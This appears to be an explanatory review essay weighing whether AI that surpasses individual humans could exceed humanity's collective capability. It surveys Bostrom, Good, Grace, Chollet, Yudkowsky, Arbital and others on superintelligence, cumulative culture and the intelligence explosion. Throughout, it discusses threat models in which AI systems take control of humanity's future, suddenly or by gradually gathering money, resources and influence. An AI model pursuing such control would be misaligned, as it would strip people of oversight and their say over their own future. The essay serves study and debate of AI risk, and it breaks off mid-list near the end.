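# Does an AI that outperforms individual humans exceed humanity's collective capability?

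## The argument from one person to everyone, and its terms

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the world start from the prediction that it will become more capable than any individual human. The conclusion is that humanity could then lose control to it. Yet people do few things of consequence alone. They run power grids, fight wars and develop vaccines in large groups, with tools and knowledge that earlier groups left behind. An AI that outperforms each person separately might or might not outperform humanity as a whole.

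In this debate, *takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether suddenly or gradually. The worry is about as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machine subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, he wrote that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

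### The inference in three steps

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans control the planet because they are more intelligent than other animals.
2. AI will become more intelligent than the most capable person.
3. So AI could overpower humanity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom clearly states step 1 in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay for the website Edge. He writes that humanity owes its dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" and not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. In his 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, he applies the idea to machines, writing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humankind's fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way.

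Step 2 compares an AI with one person, while step 3 compares it with everyone. The change is easy to miss because the word "humans" in step 1 is ambiguous. The sentence could mean that a single human is cleverer than a single chimpanzee, or that the human species, with its cities and libraries, can work out more than any other species can. The first reading matches step 2, but the species as a whole controls the planet. Bostrom's 2009 essay links the two readings by also crediting human brains with complex social organisation and the accumulation of science and technology. If he is right, the group's power comes from its members' brains. How far it does so is one of the main points in dispute.

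Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out a fuller version of the argument in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Her reconstruction has three parts:

- I. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, are likely to be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
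- II. The outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
- III. A set of such systems, on a scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans.

Parts I and II are about what AI systems would aim at, and part III is about what they could do. Grace gives two routes for part III. On the sudden route, AI destroys humanity using very powerful abilities in fields such as technology design and strategic scheming, which it either already has or gains by improving itself. On the gradual route, AI systems are more intelligent than people and so collect money, resources and influence more easily, until they control most of what matters.

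In a footnote, Grace defines "superhuman" systems as those somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Under that definition, part III means that systems each a little better than the best person can together take the future away from eight billion people. Grace observes that the argument "claims (or assumes)" that surpassing one person's mental capacities is enough to match the human capacity for gaining power. She doubts this because she attributes human success mainly to shared knowledge. Part III also refers to a *set* of systems, without specifying how many there would be or how much thinking they would do in total.

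Other readers of Bostrom have also identified this as a separate step in the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of his book, lists as its own premise the claim that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring all resources on earth, including humans, under its control. On this map, that power is not part of the definition of high intelligence and has to be argued for.

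### Four bars an AI might pass

An *individual comparison* tests an AI system against single people, whether typical, expert or the best in the world. Most exams and game matches are individual comparisons. *Collective capability* is what a group can do together, using its division of labour, tools, institutions and stored knowledge. There are at least four levels that an AI might pass between a single competent worker and the whole of humanity, and people who call an AI "superhuman" or "human-level" often don't specify which one they mean.

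The lowest of the four is the typical expert, such as an ordinary working lawyer or radiologist. Many people would match an AI that reached this level in one field, but no one would match an AI that reached it in every field, because nobody is an expert in everything. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore grant in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, that such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though a lesser one than the kind they discuss.

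The next bar is the best individual, such as the strongest chess player or the most gifted mathematician. Step 2 of the inference and Grace's footnote both refer to this bar.

The next level above the best individual is the largest organisation, such as a corporation, an army or a whole research field. Organisations far outdo any one person on work that can be split into parts. The explainer *are corporations superintelligent* gives as examples designing every component of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It adds that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. An AI could therefore outperform an organisation on a task where speed matters and still do far worse than it on another.

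The highest bar is humanity with its tools and records. An early article in The Conversation argued for using it. The article observed that people usually picture human intelligence as the raw brainpower of an average individual, whose brain has changed little in about 100,000 years. Since then humans have added language, writing, the printing press and the internet, and they now pool their knowledge globally. Much of this pool consists of *cumulative culture*, knowledge and technique that build up over generations until no one could have invented them alone. For example, no engineer, however gifted, could get from raw sand to a modern computer chip without the discoveries of thousands of predecessors.

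This last standard also changes over time, because humans gain new tools every year, including AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first inventing one and then giving it the task. A usable definition therefore has to set a cutoff date for the tools humans may use.

"An AI" may mean one copy of a model or all of its copies together. A *copy* is one running instance, and many can run at once from the same trained weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves). Each new surgeon has to train for years, but a new copy of an AI, as Bostrom noted in 2009, can start with all the knowledge that its predecessors accumulated. Genewein and colleagues add that operators can copy a program's memory as well as its code, and can start, halt and resume copies as needed. Individual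 comparisons usually set one copy, or a few, against one person, so their results do not establish what a million copies could do.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*Superintelligence* is the general word for an AI far more capable than humans, and Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of it.

*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system. The reason to expect large gains is that digital components are much faster than neurons. Bostrom puts them at ten million times the speed, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter.

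A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that its members can divide and do in parallel, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom requires the whole to vastly outperform every current group or other thinking system across many very general domains, so today's corporations and governments do not qualify. He ties this threshold to the early twenty-first century and remarks that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the last ice ages.

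A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. It could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. Bostrom is comparing kinds of mind here, and giving humans more time or more helpers would not necessarily make up the difference.

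*Superintelligence 5* gives an example of how the first two forms differ. Suppose the task is to find one fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they worked out a clever way to share the search. Extra people would help far more with checking ten thousand separate documents. Bostrom calls the tasks that a form of superintelligence can do itself its "direct reach", which differs between forms. He thinks all three forms have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time develop the other two.

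Bostrom measures the speed and quality forms against a single human mind, but the collective form against the best existing groups. A system could therefore be superintelligent in the speed sense and still fall well short of a large organisation on work that requires many people.

### Which bar each definition uses

The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reprinted in organism.earth's collection of his quotations). This sets the best-individual bar, because it compares the machine with one person at a time. In the next sentence, Good concludes that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", which sounds like a claim about the species. He connects the two claims by arguing that designing machines is itself an intellectual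 activity, so the ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in what he called an intelligence explosion. On this argument, the first machine needs to surpass only the cleverest person, and its successors go on to surpass humanity as a whole.

Bostrom also sets the bar at the best individual humans, though one of his wordings is looser. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch gives Bostrom's working definition as a mind that far outdoes "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. "Humans" could mean individuals or humanity as a whole. Bostrom is more exact in the passage that Wilks quotes, which refers to outperforming "the best current human minds", and in the 2009 essay, which refers to "the best human brains".

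The book treats the capability of civilisation as a separate and higher level. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the following chapter, describes a chart on which machine intelligence climbs past the human level, later past the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally to "strong superintelligence". Bostrom models the climb with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

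Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort, so each gain in intelligence adds to the next. He considers transitions from human level to superintelligence that last minutes to days (fast), months to years (moderate) and decades to centuries (slow), and he thinks a fast or moderate one likely. The guide describes this as one of the most controversial arguments in the book. In a transition of days, the gap between outdoing a person and outdoing civilisation would hardly matter in practice. In a slow one, people could live for decades alongside machines that surpass any individual but not humanity as a whole.

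Yudkowsky's AI Alignment Forum entry *Superintelligent* defines terms on a graded scale. A "strongly superhuman" machine is "better than all humans by a significant margin", and a superintelligence is, in every cognitive domain, either strongly superhuman or optimal. "Optimal" covers games such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can improve on perfect play. "All humans" could again mean each person individually or everyone together.

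Genewein and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform that group and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They use "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve, which is more than most real groups manage. They also count millions of interacting copies as one ASI, so a very large number of AIs of modest ability could qualify.

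This is the largest-organisation bar, since Genewein and colleagues use a large corporation or an entire specialised research field as comparisons. It is still lower than the bar of humanity with its tools and records, because humanity works on millions of problems at once and has tools much newer than those of 2010. An ASI that beat each organisation at that organisation's own task would not necessarily beat all of them together. The choice of definition also determines which claim needs the most argument. A superintelligence by Good's definition is easier to build, but it remains to be argued that it could overpower humanity. Genewein and colleagues include much of that step in their definition, so the harder question becomes whether anyone will ever make such a system.

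Writers take three main views on whether an AI that outperforms individual humans also exceeds humanity's collective capability. The first is that this does not follow, because humans owe their power mainly to what they do and store together, which an AI does not match just by surpassing individuals. The second is that a single AI could surpass humanity by thinking well enough, because only better thinking can solve some problems, however many lesser minds work on them. The third is that many AIs could surpass humanity together, because whoever has trained one capable AI can run a great many copies of it.

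## The view that outperforming individuals is not enough

People who hold this view can accept that AI will outperform every individual, but they argue that individual ability was never the main source of human power.

### Alice, Bob and the common stock

Grace imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information. If power came from individual intelligence, Alice would have more power than Bob. Bob has more because the people who lived between her time and his kept what they discovered and passed it on. Grace accepts that intelligence produced much of what Bob enjoys, but it was the intelligence of Alice and her successors, and hardly any of it was Bob's.

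Bob also gains from better coordination. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting where several tribes trade. Bob lives among far more people and can deal with them through banks, instant messages and the internet. Grace leaves open whether intelligence produced these systems, but her point holds either way, because Bob did not have to be clever to get them.

Someone might reply that the comparison is unfair because Alice and Bob live in different societies, and that intelligence could still be a huge advantage among people with access to the same knowledge. Grace doubts this too, because today's geniuses live much as people of average intelligence do. This argument is weaker than the comparison with Alice, because living standards are a poor guide to influence. A physicist whose work makes a new weapon possible may live in the same kind of house as her neighbours.

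Grace argues that human-level intelligence with no society around it achieves almost nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She concludes that an AI merely as smart as a person should do little better than Alice, unless it also gets what a modern genius gets from living in a modern society.

Suppose that it does get all of this. Grace argues that an AI twice as smart as any human would still not have technology that is twice as good. She gives no formula, but her reasoning amounts to a simple product:

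one person's power = the common stock × that person's share of it

People work, and their pay buys them a small share of what everyone has produced. A person who is twice as smart may earn a larger share, but has to buy from the same shops as everyone else. Nobody can buy a phone twice as good as the best one on sale, however much they earn. A very smart person cannot build one alone either, because even someone who contributes twice as much as others adds almost nothing to the stock of technology.

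### The Manhattan Project

Grace's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. By her figures, it took a hundred thousand people several years. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom she calls "mythically smart", joined the project, and it still took years. She argues that people who expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to quickly invent better weapons are confusing what one person does with what a society does, and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

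Suppose a project would take 100,000 people three years, and an AI that can do the work of 1,000 people joins them. If contributions simply add up, the project finishes about eleven days early. To halve the time, the AI would have to do as much work as all 100,000 people.

Contributions are not always additive, though. Grace finds it plausible that the project would have taken twice as many person-years without certain people, although she suspects that these were mostly people who ran things rather than people who did the science. If she is right, then by this measure those few people were worth as much as everyone else on the project put together, and an AI with the same talent for running things could save far more than eleven days. Grace also allows that an AI could get far ahead where an achievement depends on the few most capable people in a field, as with a very hard mathematics problem.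 But she doubts that a single, somewhat superhuman AI could make humans obsolete across many fields of research at once. She thinks it could at most greatly reduce the effort that one particular project requires.

Based on her model, Grace also expects moderately superhuman AI to sell its work on the market. Households today sell their labour and buy what they need instead of developing their own technology, because the shared stock of technology is so much larger than anything they could build. She expects the same reason to apply to the AI. Its inventions would then add to the stock that everybody uses, including the humans it might otherwise leave behind.

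Humans could also use other AI systems as tools. Grace points out that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an AI art program. The agent might still work more smoothly, much as a person who can multiply in their head is quicker than one who has to find a calculator. She thinks this advantage matters mostly for small and frequent tasks. Mental arithmetic helps people buy cheaper groceries, but it doesn't make them much better at large financial decisions, because anyone would take the trouble to get out a calculator for those.

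A reader makes a good reply in a comment on Grace's essay. If an AI is a better partner than a human, two AIs working together will outdo a human working with an AI. The human may even slow the pair down, because AIs can exchange information faster than people can. Better tools therefore protect humanity's position only while people add something that another AI could not.

### Civilisation as the problem solver

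François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, used a similar idea to argue against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. The explosion matters here because it is how Good got from a machine that surpasses the cleverest person to machines that leave humanity far behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, quoted the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the quoted passages, Chollet's argument has four steps.

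1. A brain becomes intelligent only in the right surroundings. Chollet says that a smart human who grew up in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to society.
2. Most human problem-solving happens outside the brain, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and science. He writes that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".
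3. Civilisation as a whole will therefore create superhuman AI, since no individual could. A superhuman AI will in turn be no more able to build something greater than itself than any single person is.
4. Civilisation has been improving its own ability to solve problems for a long time, at a roughly steady pace. Better brains will join this process without changing its character.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who makes a point close to the second step. Naam argues that groups of people who collaborate, usually with software, are already greater-than-human intelligences, and that they advance science in ways no unaided individual could.

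MIRI accepts that problem-solving depends on its surroundings but rejects the third step. Human brains may be able to build an AI only if a great many of them cooperate for a long time with a great many tools, but that would be a fact about human brains. A mind that was larger, ran faster and connected directly to its own computers might need much less help. MIRI's example is the board game Go, which people had studied for centuries when a program overtook them after three days of playing against itself. Chollet needs to explain why one system could do this in Go but not in AI research.

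*Limits to Learning*, a forum post on how AI could come to dominate, offers one such reason. A Go program can produce as many practice games as it needs, because people designed the game and its rules are fully known. Nobody can practise for the real world this way. Most new knowledge comes from trying things in the world, and most attempts fail. For example, the post notes that Europeans used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although they make arithmetic difficult. Generations of people no less intelligent than later ones failed to come up with anything better, and the system that replaced them came from outside, through translations of Arabic texts in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

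If knowledge comes mainly from trial and error, a large group has an advantage because it can try more things, regardless of how clever its members are. The post illustrates this with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Choosing the papers implies that, at some point, additional knowledge is worth more than additional intelligence.

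MIRI responds to this sort of argument by saying that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot of it. Learning a new skill might take an AI three days instead of thirty years. The disagreement is therefore about how many experiments a problem requires and how far better thinking can reduce that number. Neither MIRI nor the forum post provides measurements of this, and the answer surely differs between fields. A mathematician needs no laboratory, whereas doctors testing a drug have to wait to see how it affects their patients.

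In his fourth step, Chollet claims that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, which he takes as evidence of steady progress. MIRI broadly agrees about recent science, but blames human bureaucracies and doubts that a single unified agent would have the same trouble. It adds that the world economy has grown exponentially, even though economies also have bottlenecks. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, argues that science has sped up because scientists use their results to get more results. For instance, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

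Boaz agrees with Chollet that the individuals who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. But he thinks a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. This keeps Chollet's main idea, that the group matters more than the single brain, but removes most of its comfort, because the group's members don't have to be human.

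### A society of humans and AIs

A recent version of the view starts from AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always come from interaction between different perspectives, and that AI will develop in the same way, as a society of many minds that includes humans. They call the expectation that a single mind will improve itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

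Evans and colleagues first argue from history that each earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of group, not from a better brain. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then made cumulative culture possible. Writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. They give the example of a scribe in ancient Sumer who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and they conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

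The second argument comes from experiments on reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that these steps often resembled a conversation among people with different views who raise questions, check claims and settle disagreements. The researchers prompted and strengthened this pattern to test whether it affected the answers, and they report that it explains the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. The pattern also becomes more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers, so they don't have to train it in on purpose.

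Evans and colleagues expect the same thing to happen on a much larger scale. An agent with a hard problem can already start copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They also expect people and AIs to form mixed teams, which they call "centaurs". A person might direct many agents, or a single AI might serve many people. They foresee eight billion humans dealing with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". They therefore recommend putting as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI systems. For example, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

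If this forecast is right, no single AI will outgrow everyone else, but it is less clear that humans would keep control. One trillion agents would be 125 for every living person, and Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in this society to be non-biological. The society could grow while humans lose their say in how it is run. The paper proposes keeping humans "in the loop" and having powerful AI systems check one another, but neither safeguard follows from the claim that intelligence is social.

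The experiments on reasoning models also create a problem for the view they are meant to support, which relies on a clear difference between one mind and a group. If a single model can get some of the benefits of group discussion by itself, that difference is smaller for AI than for people, and a test of one AI system against one person may already be measuring something a little like teamwork.

The scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, argues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that the paper moves too quickly from the fact that humans achieve more together to the prediction that AI agents will too. Groups can also make their members more foolish, which he calls collective stupidity. He cites diminishing returns in academic research, where additional effort yields less than it used to, as an example of the limits to collective intelligence.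 He suggests that the good and bad effects of working together may now cancel out, in which case neither humanity nor a society of agents that learned from it would get much further. He says that nobody knows yet whether they do, and that it would be worth finding out.

He also advises against reasoning about AI by analogy with human society at all, because commercial pressure may soon push AI in a different direction. AI groups that stay similar to human ones may run into the same limits, but if they become very different, the history of language and writing and the example of the Manhattan Project are poor guides to what they will do. The advice also applies to Grace and Chollet, who infer what AI would need from what humans have needed.

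Holme's last complaint is about vested interests. He hopes that work on AI agents will not become like fields such as nuclear fusion, where the people who promise breakthroughs also stand to gain from the promise. The paper's three authors all list a research team at Google among their affiliations. This is a reason to want independent tests of the claim that conversation makes models more accurate, though it does not make their argument wrong.

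### What an AI can take from the common stock

Alice and Bob differ in what they inherited. Humanity and AI may not, because people have written down much of their common stock and developers train AI systems on that writing. The comparison shows that the stock is enormously valuable, but not that humans have an advantage over a system that can use it as well.

Grace grants this. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from what humanity has stored, and at coordinating. She adds that AI may therefore be in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, lends some support to the first half of her guess. He observes that a language model can draw on immensely more knowledge than any individual has, although he does not think such models have any drive to dominate people.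 Chollet's jungle example also fits today's systems badly, because a language model, though it has no childhood in human society, is trained largely on what that society wrote down.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) go further than Grace and deny that AI can take part in collective intelligence at all. They call it a category error to compare AI with human intelligence as though the two competed on the same terms. They are right that exams and essays compare AI only with individuals. But their claim that AI systems "do not cooperate" and process information in isolation is too strong. Agents that divide a task among several copies and combine the results are cooperating in at least a practical sense, and AI agents already have their own social network, Moltbook. We still need evidence on how well they cooperate.

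Rodriguez Louro and Rodger are more convincing about what the training data leaves out. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, and only a few hundred of the more than 7,000 languages people speak appear consistently on the internet. A model trained on everything online would still miss most of what speakers of the other languages know, unless someone had translated it.

Much knowledge has never been written down. Grace says people get it by copying the habits and customs around them, learning directly from other people, and using objects that others made. An apprentice potter, for example, learns how wet the clay should feel by handling it next to someone who already knows. Grace's own example is a factory, whose owner benefits from all the thinking its builders did, even if nobody wrote it down and the owner is unaware of it.

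A deeper worry is that text may not convey what it describes. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger point out that infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, and that later abstract thinking builds on this experience. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) discusses the related problem of symbol grounding, which is whether a system's symbols connect to anything in the world or only to other symbols. Bakshi, a lawyer, notes that an agent whose words had no such connection could not serve as a witness or sign a contract. On Bakshi's account, even an intelligence described as a single mind depends on institutions and inherited knowledge.

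Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. People could record more of the languages that are missing from the internet. Physical skills are harder, because an AI would need a body to practise with, or at least good sensors, or would have to rely on people who have the skill. The factory's owner can use the builders' knowledge without having it, and so could an AI that controlled the factory. It would need money and permission more than information. Grace thinks AI systems could probably learn from all these sources if they had the same options as humans, which people might decide not to give them.

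None of these writers estimates how much of humanity's capability depends on unwritten knowledge. Such knowledge probably matters less in mathematics and software, where most of the work is already in symbols, than in surgery or chip manufacturing. An AI might therefore overtake large groups of experts in some fields while still depending on ordinary workers in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, warns against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test.

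### Whether the argument sets a limit on AI

Chollet and Grace draw conclusions of very different strength from similar observations. In his title, Chollet calls the intelligence explosion impossible. To support that claim, he needs to show that no AI could ever contribute much more to AI research than a person does, and his evidence is that no person ever has. This does not establish a limit for other kinds of minds. At most, it supports a warning that a brilliant system may still achieve little without the right surroundings.

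Grace claims much less. She says that some of the gaps she finds in the case for AI risk can probably be filled. She concludes that a small number of somewhat superhuman systems would probably not take over or destroy the world rapidly, and adds that only an entity on the scale of a society should be expected to produce what a society produces. This leaves open the possibility that AI systems could reach that scale together, and she accepts that a set of them might be more capable than a large number of people. Her argument therefore shows that the usual premise is not enough to prove the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true.

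AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later list from the group that published Grace's essay, includes a version of the premise that takes account of her objection. In this version, humans dominate other animals because of "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". The list still includes the objection that human power may come from culture and artefacts instead of individual minds. But anyone who uses this version has to show that AI systems will surpass people in coordination as well as in thinking, and comparisons with individuals provide almost no evidence about coordination.

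## The view that a better mind can outdo any number of lesser ones

Even Grace accepts that in one kind of case, beating the best person means beating everyone. Grace points out in a footnote that if several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty level 9 but nobody can solve one of level 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either. This assumes that nobody can break the level 10 problem into a series of level 9 ones. The first AI that can solve it is only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it is ahead of all of them together. Grace treats this case as an exception, but people who hold the second view think that many of the most important problems are like this, so a mind of higher quality could surpass humanity by solving them.

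### Why more people may not help

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. In MIRI's reply, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that the real world is full of patterns, unlike a random sample of possible problems, and that some methods can find more kinds of patterns than others.

His example is a coin that may be biased. Someone who has no idea how biased it is, and who has seen M heads and N tails, can use Laplace's rule of succession:

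probability of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. With enough flips, it can learn any fixed bias. But suppose the coin repeats the pattern heads, tails, tails. After 300 flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 101/302, or about one third, and more flips will not improve its predictions. A person would notice the pattern and predict each flip almost perfectly.

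Yudkowsky uses the example to show that some minds are more general than others, but it also shows why adding more minds may not help. A thousand predictors that all apply Laplace's rule to the same flips will all answer "one third", so their vote or average will be "one third" too. A single predictor that can recognise repetition will do better than the whole group. Human groups have an advantage over these predictors because their members think differently, so one person may notice what the others miss. The argument is therefore strongest for ideas that no member of the group could reach.

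Yudkowsky also imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a good way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, and asking a thousand of their contemporaries would not help. People in 2017 had this knowledge because of five more centuries of shared discoveries, the advantage that Grace and Chollet emphasise, and not because they had better brains. The example shows that a better understanding can matter more than greater numbers, but Yudkowsky also needs to show that a better mind could reach such an understanding largely by itself.

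### Whether people "stack"

Grace tests the case for AI risk by replacing the AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and do not fully share human values, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. If the argument fails for corporations, its supporters need to say what makes AI different. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, answered on Twitter that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps". He added that if they could, people would need to give those corporations human values too.

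Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, gives a longer version of this answer. Some work divides well among many people, which is why Boeing's best passenger aircraft is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But other work hardly divides at all. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than the best player on its staff, and it would have lost to the world champion. A company also can't think faster than its employees.

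A machine might escape these limits. Employees added to an organization have to explain things to one another in words, but the builders of an AI could enlarge a single mind, whose parts would exchange information far more quickly. Arbital suggests that this could solve problems that need "one BIG brain".

The main evidence that a group's ability doesn't grow in proportion to its size is a chess game known as Kasparov versus the World. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that a brain can defeat a thousand others without having a thousand times the processing power of one. Somewhat more talent and practice can be enough, he argues, because people exchange ideas slowly through speech. However, this was only one game, and an online forum is not a well-run organisation.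 The result also depends on the available tools, since any amateur with a modern chess program could now beat Kasparov.

Whether an AI could take over depends partly on whether strategy is more like Go or aircraft design. Arbital compares strategy to Go, and claims that corporations usually make worse strategic decisions than their smartest employee would. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can combine many people's forecasts, but Arbital identifies no similar method for combining their strategic judgement. Robert Miles's AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* similarly claims that companies usually outsmart their competitors because they have a few unusually smart decision-makers, not because a hundred reasonably smart people work together.

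Neither Arbital nor Miles provides measurements. Even if they are right, winning takes more than strategy. An army also needs weapons, transport and food, and the work of supplying these divides well among many people. An AI that planned better than all of humanity would still need machines or people to carry out its plans.

Some people, unlike Soares, call human groups superintelligent. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks of superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself and holds that it has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Arbital objects to using such a label to draw conclusions about machines, because human groups lack many of the abilities that would make a superintelligent machine dangerous. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. Weyl's use of "superintelligence"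 fits the group that designs an aircraft, while Soares and Arbital reserve the word for something that could also win at Go.

### What human geniuses can show

Chollet and Grace both use the limited power of human geniuses as evidence. Chollet argues that if intelligence gave people great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have taken over the world. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says that all humans are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Albert Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run 10,000 times faster.

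Yudkowsky also argues that Einstein could not have had a complex mental ability that other people lack altogether. Suppose an ability requires ten separate genetic parts, and half of the population carries each part. The chance that one person has all ten is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Natural selection can hardly favour an ability that appears so rarely, so complex abilities can evolve only if almost everyone in the species has the parts.

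If this is right, von Neumann's career is weak evidence about what AI could do. A brain 100 times the size of his might transform the world or might achieve little more than he did, and his career would have looked the same in either case. This is a good answer to Chollet, but it doesn't show which possibility is true. Yudkowsky's argument that much better minds would be much more powerful relies heavily on the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

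Grace doubts that people's abilities are so similar, even if their brains are built alike. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. She cites a rough estimate that amateurs are 400 to 2,800 points above random play, so the human range may be about as wide as the gap between random and amateur play. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach world champion level until 1997. If other skills are similar, we can learn something from the differences between people about what greater ability can achieve.

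### Whether anything learns faster than culture

The second view also needs an answer to people who attribute human dominance to culture. A participant in an online forum debate wrote out the one they would expect from Yudkowsky, whose side they favour:

1. Culture outdid genetic evolution because people can try out and pass on new ideas much faster than natural selection can spread new genes.
2. The speed of trial and error was therefore what mattered.
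3. Any process with even faster trial and error would outdo culture in the same way.
4. The history of culture is no evidence for or against the existence of a faster process.

This removes an objection to the second view but gives no reason to believe it. Anyone who expects an AI to overtake human culture still has to identify the faster process. Yudkowsky suggests self-play, the method used to train AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the previous section. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, started from a large collection of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero used none. Yudkowsky answers the objection that the real world is not a game by arguing that human civilisation also had to teach itself: "we didn't learn from aliens". He sees no reason why an AI could not learn to do science in a similar way.

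But humanity took thousands of years to learn what it knows, and even a faster mind would have to wait for the results of some experiments. Yudkowsky allows for this when he imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers run at normal speed. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. They would still do a year's work in about a week. But AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, and the gain would be smaller in a field where each experiment takes months.

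### Replacing the inference with continued growth

Another way to answer Grace is to stop claiming that an AI slightly better than the best person could overpower everyone. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, do this. They object that "somewhat more capable than the most capable human" is too vague to tell us how dangerous a system would be. In outline, their version of the argument is:

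1. By default, people will keep building more and more capable AI systems.
2. At some level of capability, AI systems will be able to overpower humanity.
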